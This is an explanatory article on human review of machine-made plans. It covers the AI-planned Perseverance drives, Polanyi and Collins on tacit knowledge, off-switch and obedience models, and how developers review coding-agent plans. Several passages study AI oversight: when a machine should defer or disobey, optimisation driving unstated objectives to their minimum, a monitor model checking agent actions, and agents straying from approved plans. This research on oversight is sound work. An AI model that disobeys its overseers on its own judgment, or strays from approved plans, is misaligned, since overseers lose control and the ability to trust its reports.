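# Human review of machine-generated plans and the unstated context reviewers supply

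## What a machine-made plan leaves out

Human review of machine-generated plans means that a person inspects what a computer system proposes, and approves, changes or rejects it, before anyone carries it out. A plan here is any description of intended actions, or any design, that a person can read in advance, such as a set of changes to a program, a route for a vehicle, or an arrangement of radiation beams for a patient. The planner is the system that produces it. Engineers, doctors and dispatchers were reviewing computer-made plans long before AI systems could draft one for almost any task, and many more people do so now. A plan can be free of contradiction, and correct given everything the planner had, and still be wrong because the planner lacked some fact or judgement. If the reviewer does not supply this missing context, often nobody does.

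### The Perseverance drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Mars rover Perseverance drove two routes planned by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which operates the rover, led the work. The drives covered 210 and 246 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes them as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

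Nobody can steer a Mars rover live, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. Human planners instead draw a chain of waypoints and send it all at once. Waypoints are fixed places, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Between them, an onboard system called AutoNav steers around the obstacles in its view, but it cannot plan far ahead. Errors can be final, as when Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

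For the December drives, Claude had high-resolution orbital images and slope data from digital elevation models, which are maps of terrain height. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers also supplied data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples in the images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, critiqued and revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL uses for this purpose. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation using a virtual replica of the rover. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards on the way.

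Anthropic reports that the people who then reviewed the route made only minor changes. In the one it describes, the path ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude did not have, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route more precisely there than Claude had. Nothing in this account suggests that the drivers reasoned better than Claude from the same evidence. Anthropic does not credit the simulation with the change either, which is unsurprising, since a simulation can test a route only against the terrain that somebody has put into it.

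JPL's own account seems to conflict with this. JPL describes the AI as using "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on", which, read strictly, means the humans had no images that Claude lacked. JPL most likely meant the orbital images and slope data, the only inputs its release goes on to list.

The evidence from this case is thin. It consists of two drives, and the two organisations that ran them wrote both accounts. A trade report in R&D World names no other sources. Neither account gives the number of changes or the time the reviewers spent. The rover drove only the edited route, so nobody knows whether the original would have harmed it. The engineers' estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time is a forecast. Ten months later, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described the waypoints as "selected by rover planners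 on Earth". The drives show that a reviewer can add something to a competent machine-made plan, and what sort of thing it may be, but not how often this happens or how much it helps.

### Three kinds of missing context

The rover's ground-level images are an example of unread data, which is missing context that somebody has recorded where the planner did not or could not look. Giving the planner the file is easy in principle, but someone must first realise that it is relevant to the plan. That may become obvious only when a reviewer who has seen the images looks at the route.

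Unwritten knowledge is context that people could state but have not recorded. For example, a driver might know that the geologists want to end the day beside a certain outcrop because one of them mentioned it in conversation. The mission's archives would not contain this preference, though the driver could easily write it down. People leave such things unwritten because they are busy or do not realize that others lack the information. JPL's engineers presumably turned some unwritten knowledge into text when they assembled their driving experience for Claude.

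Tacit knowledge, in the strict sense, is know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose best-known statement of it, in *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). His standard examples are skills. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observes that he can say he knows how to ride a bicycle, but this does not mean he can tell how he keeps his balance.

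Polanyi also offered an explanation of why people fail to put such knowledge into words. A person who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on its features without attending to them. Polanyi calls the face focal and the features subsidiary. We can describe what is focal, but we may be unsure, or quite ignorant, of what we know only as subsidiary. If we turn our full attention to one feature, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. A reviewer's judgement likewise depends on relying on cues without attending to them. Asking the reviewer to list those cues directs attention to them, so the list may be a poor guide to what the reviewer actually relied on.

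People now use "tacit" for nearly anything that is not in the manual. To make the term more precise, the sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort, and it stays tacit only because of social relations, such as who talks to whom and who assumes what. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and a person learns it by living among its members. Riding a bicycle through city traffic, for example, requires a sense of what other road users will tolerate. Relational tacit knowledge is roughly what the previous paragraphs called unwritten knowledge. Only the somatic and collective kinds are tacit in the strict sense, and unread data is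 not tacit at all.

The division is harder to apply to a real judgement than it looks. An experienced rover driver, for example, might stop at a slope on a planned route and say that it looks wrong, without being able to explain why.

Some of this may be unread data. Terrain that is safe in its geometry, neither too steep nor too rough, can still make the wheels slip, as Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, point out. The rover records slip as it drives. It compares the position implied by the turning of its wheels with the position implied by its cameras, and divides the gap by the distance the wheels should have covered:

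slip = |wheel position − camera position| / wheel distance

A value of 0 means the rover moved as far as its wheels turned, and a value of 1 means the wheels turned but the rover didn't move. If our driver vaguely remembers a bad reading from similar ground, that reading is in the logs.

Some of the context a plan leaves out may be unwritten. For example, a reviewer has a hunch about some ripples, and a patient colleague learns by asking a few questions that they resemble a patch that gave trouble last spring. The reviewer had a reason for the hunch, but nobody had asked for it. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge.

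Some of what reviewers know may also be somatic, or held in the body. Vertesi (2012) spent more than two years with the team of an earlier Mars mission, and *Seeing like a Rover* describes how its members used their own bodies in deciding where to send their robots. The team of the rover Curiosity made trips to Death Valley, and an account that Nerlich (2012) quotes says the trips helped them "develop a gut sense of the Martian terrain". This suggests that they could not easily have got that sense from a document. How wrong a slope must look before a driver objects is probably a collective standard, which newcomers absorb by working alongside experienced colleagues.

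The hunch therefore combines more than one kind. The division separates the parts of a judgement, and a driver may express all of them in a single sentence.

A further difficulty is that know-how may reach a machine without being put into words, as work by Chiu and colleagues suggests. They trained a model on some 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving, using about 43,000 images with the matching slip, tilt, acceleration and suspension readings. The model learned to rank patches of ground by how much the rover had slipped on them. The training data also included, as contrasting examples, rocks and sand ripples that the human planners or the onboard software had chosen to avoid. The drivers did not have to explain their choices, because the rover's tracks already recorded them. The team then tested the model on 35 Martian days of driving outside the training data, counting protruding rocks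 and the ground with the highest slip as hazardous. Given one hazardous and one safe point at random, the model rated the hazardous one as worse about 87% of the time. At the threshold for which the team reports results, the model found roughly 70% of the hazardous points, and about one in six of the points it flagged was safe.

When Chiu and colleagues left out the training step that linked images to readings from the rover's body, such as tilt and suspension, the rank correlation between predicted and measured slip fell from 0.72 to 0.32. These readings are ordinary recorded numbers, so they seem only loosely comparable to somatic knowledge.

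It is unclear how much of an experienced driver's judgment the model has captured. It was compared with three other learning methods, not with experienced drivers, and the trial on a physical rover took place mostly on flat ground strewn with boulders, which doesn't test judgment of slopes. Still, the result shows that knowledge can be tacit in the strict sense, meaning that nobody can put it into words, without being unavailable to a planner. A team that wants to know why its reviewers keep changing a certain sort of plan would do well to look for a record of the reason, then ask the reviewers, before concluding that the reason can't be put into words.

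### Why no plan states everything

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made the classic argument that no amount of effort could put all of this into the plan, or even into the planner. She studied people struggling with a photocopier that had a computerised "expert help system". Its designers had assumed that action consists of carrying out a plan. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, argued instead that plans stated in advance are "necessarily vague", because they have to leave room for circumstances that nobody can foresee.

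Part of Suchman's case is that background knowledge has no end. She retells an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who asked students to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers had understood by it on the right. The work grew as he kept asking them to be more accurate and distinct. When he required that the written words alone be enough for him, the students gave up and called the task impossible. Suchman concludes that they were creating the content as they wrote, because each clarification brought in new matters that needed clarifying, rather than copying out a very long list that already existed.

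A plan does not need to be complete to work. Suchman compares it to a map, which can leave out most of the detail of the ground because the traveller will have the ground in front of them. Similarly, people who carry out a plan can look at their circumstances to see what it refers to.

Her argument was about human action, but a rover's plan is also sparse, even though a rover executes commands to the letter, much as the designers she criticised supposed that people do. A list of waypoints leaves the path between them to AutoNav, which by October 2026 had evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of the distance Perseverance had driven, according to JPL. Some facts also don't exist yet when the plan is written. In one 655-metre drive shown in Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*, the uncertainty in the rover's position grew from nothing to almost 33 metres,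 and no planner on Earth could have written the right correction into the commands beforehand.

A plan can therefore safely omit a detail if whoever carries it out will fill the gap correctly. AutoNav will find its way around a boulder that no waypoint mentions, because its cameras can measure the boulder's shape. Loose sand is riskier to leave to AutoNav, since the onboard planner judges terrain largely by geometry, which often doesn't show where the rover will slip. The drivers therefore had good reason to specify the corridor between the ripples in more detail than Claude had. For the same reason, a plan that is adequate for Suchman's traveller, who can be trusted to notice a swamp, can be dangerously incomplete for a machine that has only the map and would walk into it.

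### Omission and commission

An error of commission is something in a plan that is wrong, such as a waypoint on top of a rock or a dose ten times too high. An error of omission is something a correct plan would include that this one lacks. A wrong value in the right place is strictly both, since the right value is missing, but it is convenient to count it as a commission because there is something on the page to object to.

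A reviewer can look for commissions by checking each item in P. The reviewer may not know enough to judge every item, but the items are all listed and the list ends. To look for omissions, the reviewer has to go through R, which is not on the page. The reviewer has to supply its items from their own knowledge or from a checklist that someone else drew up from theirs. If Suchman is right, R also has no natural last item. Reading every line of P carefully does not by itself reveal what R contains that P lacks.

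Claude's route through the corridor shows the difference. A reviewer with only the route and the orbital images could have checked every waypoint and found no errors. The route needed more closely spaced waypoints in one place, but the reviewer would have had no way to see that from the waypoints already there. The drivers saw it because they already knew about the ripples. Some omissions are visible, such as a blank field on a form or a step 5 that follows a step 3. A good form can expose omissions by leaving blanks, but only for items its designer had already thought of.

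The same asymmetry makes omissions hard to measure. Experimenters commonly test reviewers with planted errors, which are known errors put into the material so that experimenters can count how many the reviewers find. That count is not enough on its own, because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every planted error. Experimenters therefore also need to count false alarms, which are correct items flagged as wrong, and calculate specificity, the share of correct items left unflagged. If an experimenter spoils 5 steps of a 50-step plan, a reviewer who flags 4 of the spoiled steps and 3 of the sound ones has found 80% of the errors, with a specificity of 42 out of 45, or about 93%. A reviewer who flags all 50 steps has found 100% of the errors, with a specificity of zero.

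This works well for commissions. Omissions have no obvious set of correct items to divide by, because a reviewer could demand any number of additions that the plan does not need. The usual solution would be to score whole plans by deleting a necessary step from some, leaving others complete, and counting how many of the complete ones the reviewer approves. But the experimenter's own list determines which plans count as complete, so a reviewer who spots a real gap that the experimenter overlooked will be recorded as raising a false alarm. The experimenter also cannot plant an omission that depends on knowledge only the reviewer has.

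## Two models of what a human veto is worth

Whether a review was worth having depends on the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates, how much harm the errors would have done, and what is lost when the reviewer rejects a good plan. Two mathematical models, both by AI safety researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, help to put a value on a human veto. One concerns a single decision about a single plan. The other concerns the objective that a planner optimises, and gives a reason to expect trouble in whatever that objective leaves out.

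### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine that serves a person has a reason to let that person switch it off. In their game, the machine can take one action, which is worth U to the person. It can act at once, for a payoff of U; stop, for a payoff of 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to decide, which amounts to submitting a plan for review. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

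The researchers were mainly thinking of a machine that is unsure about the person's preferences, but a footnote extends the point to missing factual context. Even a machine that knew the person's preferences perfectly could choose something disastrous if it "lacks some key datum" that the person has.

A rational person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. The outcome is then U or 0, whichever is larger, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the machine's probabilities. Without the person, the machine must make one choice to cover every case. Acting is worth E[U] on average and stopping is worth 0, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

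gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because a person who chooses case by case can always do at least as well as a machine that makes one choice for all cases. It is zero when the machine is certain that U is not negative, or certain that it is not positive, since the person would then never choose differently. Uncertainty about the size of U does not matter by itself, so a plan that might be worth 5 or 500 gains nothing from this kind of review.

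Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 a hidden constraint makes it worth −60. Acting without review has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so a planner without a reviewer should go ahead. A reviewer who knows whether the constraint applies lets the good plans through and stops the bad ones, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gain of 6 is the average loss the vetoes prevent.

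Real reviewers miss things, and their time costs something. Say that the reviewer notices the constraint, when there is one, with probability q, wrongly vetoes a good plan with probability f, and costs c per plan. This extension is an illustration and not a result of the paper. Review is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − f) − 0.1 × 60 × (1 − q) − c = 3 + 6q − 9f − c

and the gain over acting is 6q − 9f − c. A reviewer who notices the constraint 70% of the time and vetoes 10% of good plans (q = 0.7, f = 0.1) adds 3.3, less the cost of the review. A reviewer who always notices it but also vetoes 70% of good plans (q = 1, f = 0.7) adds −0.3 even if the review is free. This reviewer has a perfect detection record, and the team would do better without them. The radiotherapy experiments described later measured both rates.

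False alarms matter more as planners improve. If the constraint applies to only one plan in a hundred, the gain becomes 0.6q − 9.9f − c, and even a reviewer who never misses it does more harm than good if they veto more than about 6% of good plans.

The illustration undervalues reviewers in one respect, because it treats a veto as final. The drivers of Perseverance edited Claude's route rather than rejecting it. A reviewer who can repair the plan turns −60 into +10 instead of 0, which raises the 6q term to 7q, and a false alarm may then cause only a delay.

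*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a related rule for deciding which items a person should check. An item is worth reviewing when the probability that it is already correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the probability that it is wrong after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. If L is 100, c is 5 and r is 2%, people should check any item with less than a 93% chance of being correct. The threshold depends on r, c and L, so no single cutoff suits every item.

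### Reviewers who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a fallible, "noisily rational" person, who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the person is. Such a person errs mostly when little is at stake. With β = 10, they would let the −60 plan through about once in 400 times but would veto the +10 plan 27% of the time. This is a poor description of a reviewer who lacks context, because someone who has never heard of the hidden constraint is no more likely to notice it when the consequences are terrible.

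Their broader conclusion does not depend on that formula. Whether the machine should defer depends on how uncertain it is and how unreliable the person is. A machine that is certain of U should defer only to someone who never errs. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a person who knows her own preferences but sometimes gives orders that do not serve them. The robot estimates her preferences from her orders so far. The researchers prove that a robot acting on the best such estimate does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, though it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational.

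The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about, so it counts against giving reviewers the last word only where that assumption holds. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

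A planner with missing context is much like the robot with missing features. If it has only orbital images, it can't represent the reason a driver asks for closer waypoints, so it may treat the request as needless caution and classify a good override as a human mistake.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect this. One version of their robot adopts whatever preferences make the orders so far most probable. It should follow almost any first order, since some set of preferences will nearly always explain a single order. If the robot finds during a trial period that it would often have rejected the first order under its model, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go back to obeying. In the simulations, a robot with a trial period of ten orders did better than one without this check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. If a planner's model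 often can't explain reviewers' overrides, the team might likewise check the planner's inputs before blaming the reviewers.

### When both sides have private information

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine does. A software reviewer rarely does, because the coding agent may have read files the reviewer has never opened. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side its own partial view and found that always asking the person can then be a mistake, even if the person is perfectly rational and both sides want the same thing.

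In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files the user no longer wants. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
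|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing from the question. On version 1.0, she faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. It then loses 1 when it runs legacy code on version 2.0, but it gains the +3 that the user would have refused on version 1.0, and the average payoff rises to 7/4.

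One might expect a better-informed reviewer to deserve more questions. Garber and colleagues show with a variant that this can be wrong. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. She can now tell version 1.0 from 1.1, so she refuses type B only on 1.0, and the average rises to 4/3. Asking every time would average 7/6, because she would not know which type she was approving and would refuse type A on version 1.0 too, losing the +1.

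In general, if one side's information adds nothing to what the other side has, the better-informed side can make the decision alone. An assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss, and it never needs to defer to a person who can pass on everything they have observed. In the file-deletion example, a note stating the type of code would let the user approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. A message that conveys less than the full observation may not lead the assistant to defer more. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one more message makes it defer less, although the expected payoff does not fall.

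These examples are constructed, and the researchers leave open how often similar cases arise in practice. The games also last only one round, and human feedback in them is free. They show that the right amount of review depends on who has which information, which later studies of forecasts and delivery routes examine with real data.

In both file-deletion examples, the user would give the same answers even if she read nothing into being asked. In other cases, selective asking helps only if the reviewer understands why she is being asked. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors have detected a damaged shelf bracket. Its planned grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The supervisor cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, which makes the grasp worth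 49 on average, so she would approve it. Asking her would subtract 100 from the payoff without changing the outcome, so the robot goes ahead, and the stack will probably topple. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the grasp.

Tong therefore suggests making such questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. This works for hazards the planner has detected, but not for missing context, because a planner with no sign of the hidden constraint has no reason to ask about it. A team that cuts back on routine approvals to make the remaining ones meaningful may cut the reviews in which someone would have noticed the constraint.

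### What the objective leaves out

The 10% chance of a hidden constraint in the worked example was an assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a reason why a planner's optimisation might make hidden harm more likely.

A hypothetical depot has 100 staff hours a week to divide between deliveries and vehicle maintenance. The true value of a week is the square root of the delivery hours plus the square root of the maintenance hours, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The planner's objective counts only deliveries.

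| Delivery hours | Maintenance hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Starting from the first row, the planner's early changes are improvements. But every hour moved out of maintenance raises the planner's score, so it keeps moving them until none are left. This happens even if the score doesn't penalize maintenance, because maintenance uses hours that deliveries could use.

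The paper's first theorem states this generally. The world has several attributes that people value, but the objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, and raising any included attribute always raises the objective. If optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is then at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so optimisation would not have settled.

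The depot's true value falls from about 14 to 10 and no further, because maintenance hours cannot go below zero. A loss with such a limit may be tolerable, but a further theorem gives the conditions under which there is no limit. For every level of value, however low, the set of states that the resources allow and that are at least that good must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or bad. When this holds, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes true value down to a given level or below, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary for a guarantee covering every incomplete objective. Diminishing returns on every attribute are typically enough to ensure it, given some technical assumptions.

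In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the theorem but doubts that it explains ordinary failures. Neth first objects that the lower limits may prevent the harm. In an example with two values, happiness and beauty, a planner that maximises happiness alone raises total value from 4 to about 4.25 from one starting point, but lowers it from 6 to about 4.25 from another. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value with a floor, although optimisation can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Both objections seem right, but neither refutes the first theorem, which is more useful to reviewers than the second because it indicates where to look.

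An objective can also include everything and still be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction with four possible settings. The machine's scores match the human scores for three settings, but it gives its top score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so nobody could check the objective against all of them. Reviewing the plan is much easier here because a person has to judge only the setting the machine chose.

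Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to have a person check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the machine off. This guarantees nothing if the machine may waste resources, since it could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere before the next check. They therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers unmentioned attributes only to raise mentioned ones. The person should then name the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. Small enough steps are certain to be improvements until all the attributes add the same value per unit.

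At the depot's starting point, another delivery hour adds about 0.08 and another maintenance hour about 0.06, so the person is right to name deliveries. The two added values are equal at 50 hours each, which is where the person should stop the planner. The person can stop it close to that point if it moves 5 hours between checks, but if it moves 28, deliveries already have 64 hours by the first check and the whole gain is lost.

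The guarantee also assumes that the person can see every attribute, including those absent from the objective, and can tell which now matters most. A manager who sees only the delivery figures would keep renewing the same objective. The paper's other remedy would avoid this assumption by having the machine hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard to do when there are many unmentioned attributes and nobody has a list of them.

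## How software developers review the plans of coding agents

Software developers now review machine-made plans as routine work. They often do much less than the reviewers in the previous section's models, who consider each plan and answer according to what they know. Some of the developers' reasons for doing less are good.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository (the folder that holds a program's files and their history), runs tools and changes files with little supervision. Three widely used agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, each have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes before making any.

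### Plan mode

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for a new component in a program's user interface. The agent reads related files to find out where the component belongs and how neighbouring components work, and runs commands to trace how data moves between the interface and the rest of the program. It then drafts a plan that lists the files it would change and describes the changes. In Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions before this research.

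A developer using Anthropic's Claude Code can then approve the plan and let the agent carry on without routine interruptions, approve it but check each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The developer can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The agent normally cannot edit the program's source until the developer approves the plan, and it starts work once they do.

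The first answer on Anthropic's list puts the agent into "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks its actions in place of the developer. That model blocks actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. It guards against harmful actions but has no better access than the agent to facts that nobody wrote down. A developer who picks this answer may read nothing more until the code is finished, so the plan is the last point at which missing context is easy to add. New sessions now usually start in auto mode, so many tasks get no plan review unless the developer asks for it.

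After a developer checks a plan, the agent uses it as a detailed instruction. Felder and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which appropriate plans helped the agents resolve issues, but agents with poor plans did worse than those with no plan. The agents also often strayed from their plans.

### What the agents did not know

Before building Waypoint, a plan-review tool described in a later section, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about how they used plans at work. They recruited the ten through their own professional networks. Nine worked at large software companies, and one was a student with some industry experience. A sample this small and selective can show that a habit exists but not how common it is.

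One interviewee described a plan that depended on something the company's network would not allow. Another team had documented the constraint deep in its own wiki, but the agent had overlooked it, which is a clear case of unread data. A second interviewee said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head", which makes them unwritten knowledge. A third said their main blind spot was "whether the right context was set".

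The interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request rather than whether its proposal would work. Developers can easily check the agent's understanding because they know what they asked for, but judging whether the proposal will work may take knowledge that they don't have either. Somebody who had never seen the other team's wiki page could have read the plan line by line and found nothing wrong with it.

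For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in open-source projects they had already contributed to. The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons and resolved 16 of the other 29. All 19 worked at Microsoft, and most had never used such an agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. The developers mostly reacted to code rather than written plans, so the study is only indirect evidence about plan review.

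Kumar and colleagues list the agent's lack of tacit knowledge among the obstacles, meaning knowledge that comes from experience and not from documents. Neither of their examples clearly involves tacit knowledge in the strict sense. In one, a test run was taking a long time, and the developer knew from experience of the project that this meant the tests were failing. The developer could have told the agent this, but worked on the issue by hand until the agent found out for itself. In the other, the agent explained the code in a way that seemed to contradict a maintainer's comments on the issue, and the developer became very sceptical of it. The comments were available to the agent, but it may have lacked a sense of how much a maintainer's word counts, which is closer to Collins's collective tacit knowledge. A stronger model might well find the comments and weigh them properly, but it couldn't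 look up what the slow tests meant if nobody had recorded it.

Kumar and colleagues also examined whether developers resolved more issues when they supplied "expert knowledge". This meant facts about the project that were in neither the issue nor the test logs, such as "Usually we don't set an upperbound". Developers resolved 14 of 22 issues (64%) when they supplied such knowledge and 2 of 7 (29%) when they didn't. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few issues, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, by an exact test. The researchers also didn't assign developers to supply or withhold knowledge, and those who knew a project well might have succeeded more often anyway.

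Developers included some of this knowledge in 49% of the prompts that asked for a new change and in 65% of those that asked the agent to refine a change it had already made. People seem to remember a convention when they see something that breaks it. This is perhaps the best argument for plan mode, because a plan gives developers something to react to before any code exists. It works only if the plan is specific enough for developers to see where it breaks a convention.

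In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) offer some reasons why developers don't say everything at the start, based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen used agents several times a week or more, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. Confidentiality agreements and competition made developers at other companies reluctant to talk, so 12 of the 17 came from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

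Some of these developers felt they over-explained. One kept telling the agent to use Python, although that seemed obvious. Another gave an example of the opposite problem, in which someone asks for a program that plans a journey from X to Y with a break at T, and the agent codes the three stops. A good solution would also let the user set the length of the break, which was not in the request. A third developer pointed out that writing a prompt means turning scattered thoughts into a coherent story in about 15 seconds. Developers do not always know in advance how much to tell an agent, or when explaining a job will take longer than doing it. Garfinkel's students had the same trouble with their written-out conversation, even though they had more time.

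### Skimming the plan, or skimming the code

Six of Felder and colleagues' ten interviewees skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan, and another would read at most one page. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said they no longer talked the plan through, and that agents asked for confirmation so often that hitting "Enter, Enter, Enter" had become a habit.

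The five who accepted plans they did not fully understand often did so because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the result. The developer who gave plans less than five minutes read the resulting code line by line. But the one-page reader once skipped a section that, by their own account, would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

If reading a plan in full takes ten minutes and a missed problem wastes thirty, full reading saves time only when it prevents such a problem in more than one plan out of three. Skimming can therefore be the right choice for small, reversible changes. The interviewees planned more carefully when the stakes were higher, as with large features, unfamiliar systems, sensitive components and work that depended on other teams. However, developers have to judge the stakes before they read a plan closely, and they will not consider a constraint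 that nobody has mentioned.

Inspecting the code later works well for catching errors in what the agent wrote, but less well for catching missing context, because context missing from the plan is also missing from the code. A program that needs a forbidden network connection can be readable and correct in every line, and the developer will learn no more about the wiki from inspecting it than from skimming the plan.

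Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who saved effort in the opposite way. Five of the 17 relied on the plan when reviewing the finished work, treating it as what the researchers call a faithful proxy for what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan", one said, adding that they did not care what the agent did in between. Another settled a series of specifications one at a time so that the agent could "blindly follow" a list of tasks. Critiquing every step, this developer said, was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. At least one developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked.

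Treating the plan as a proxy assumes that the agent follows it, and the study by Liu and others found that agents often do not. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from the code. Even an agent that follows the plan exactly will build the wrong thing if the plan lacks the network constraint.

Some developers skim the plan because they will read the code later, while others skim the code because they have already read the plan. One interviewee barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Either habit is defensible as long as the other check happens. But a developer who has both habits, or two colleagues who each rely on the other's reading, can deploy a change that nobody has read closely. Neither set of interviews measured how often this occurs.

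Developers also review plans less closely when they know less about the material. Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants trusted the agent when they were working with unfamiliar material. One said of libraries they had never used, "I usually will have to trust the model". This is reasonable in a sense, because a reviewer with no relevant knowledge can add little by studying the plan for longer. But their approval is then almost no evidence that the plan is sound, so it would be sensible to show the plan to somebody who knows the library.

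### What an approval rate can show

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira, has counted how often its engineers approve plans. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a system built on GPT-4 that the company introduced to its own staff from July 2024. The engineer picks an issue in Jira, and HULA proposes which files to change and how. The engineer can edit the plan, ask for another one with extra instructions, or approve it. HULA writes the code only after the engineer approves the plan. If satisfied with the code, the engineer opens a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review the change before it joins the main program.

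Over two months, engineers used HULA on 663 issues:

| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged the change | 56 | 59% |

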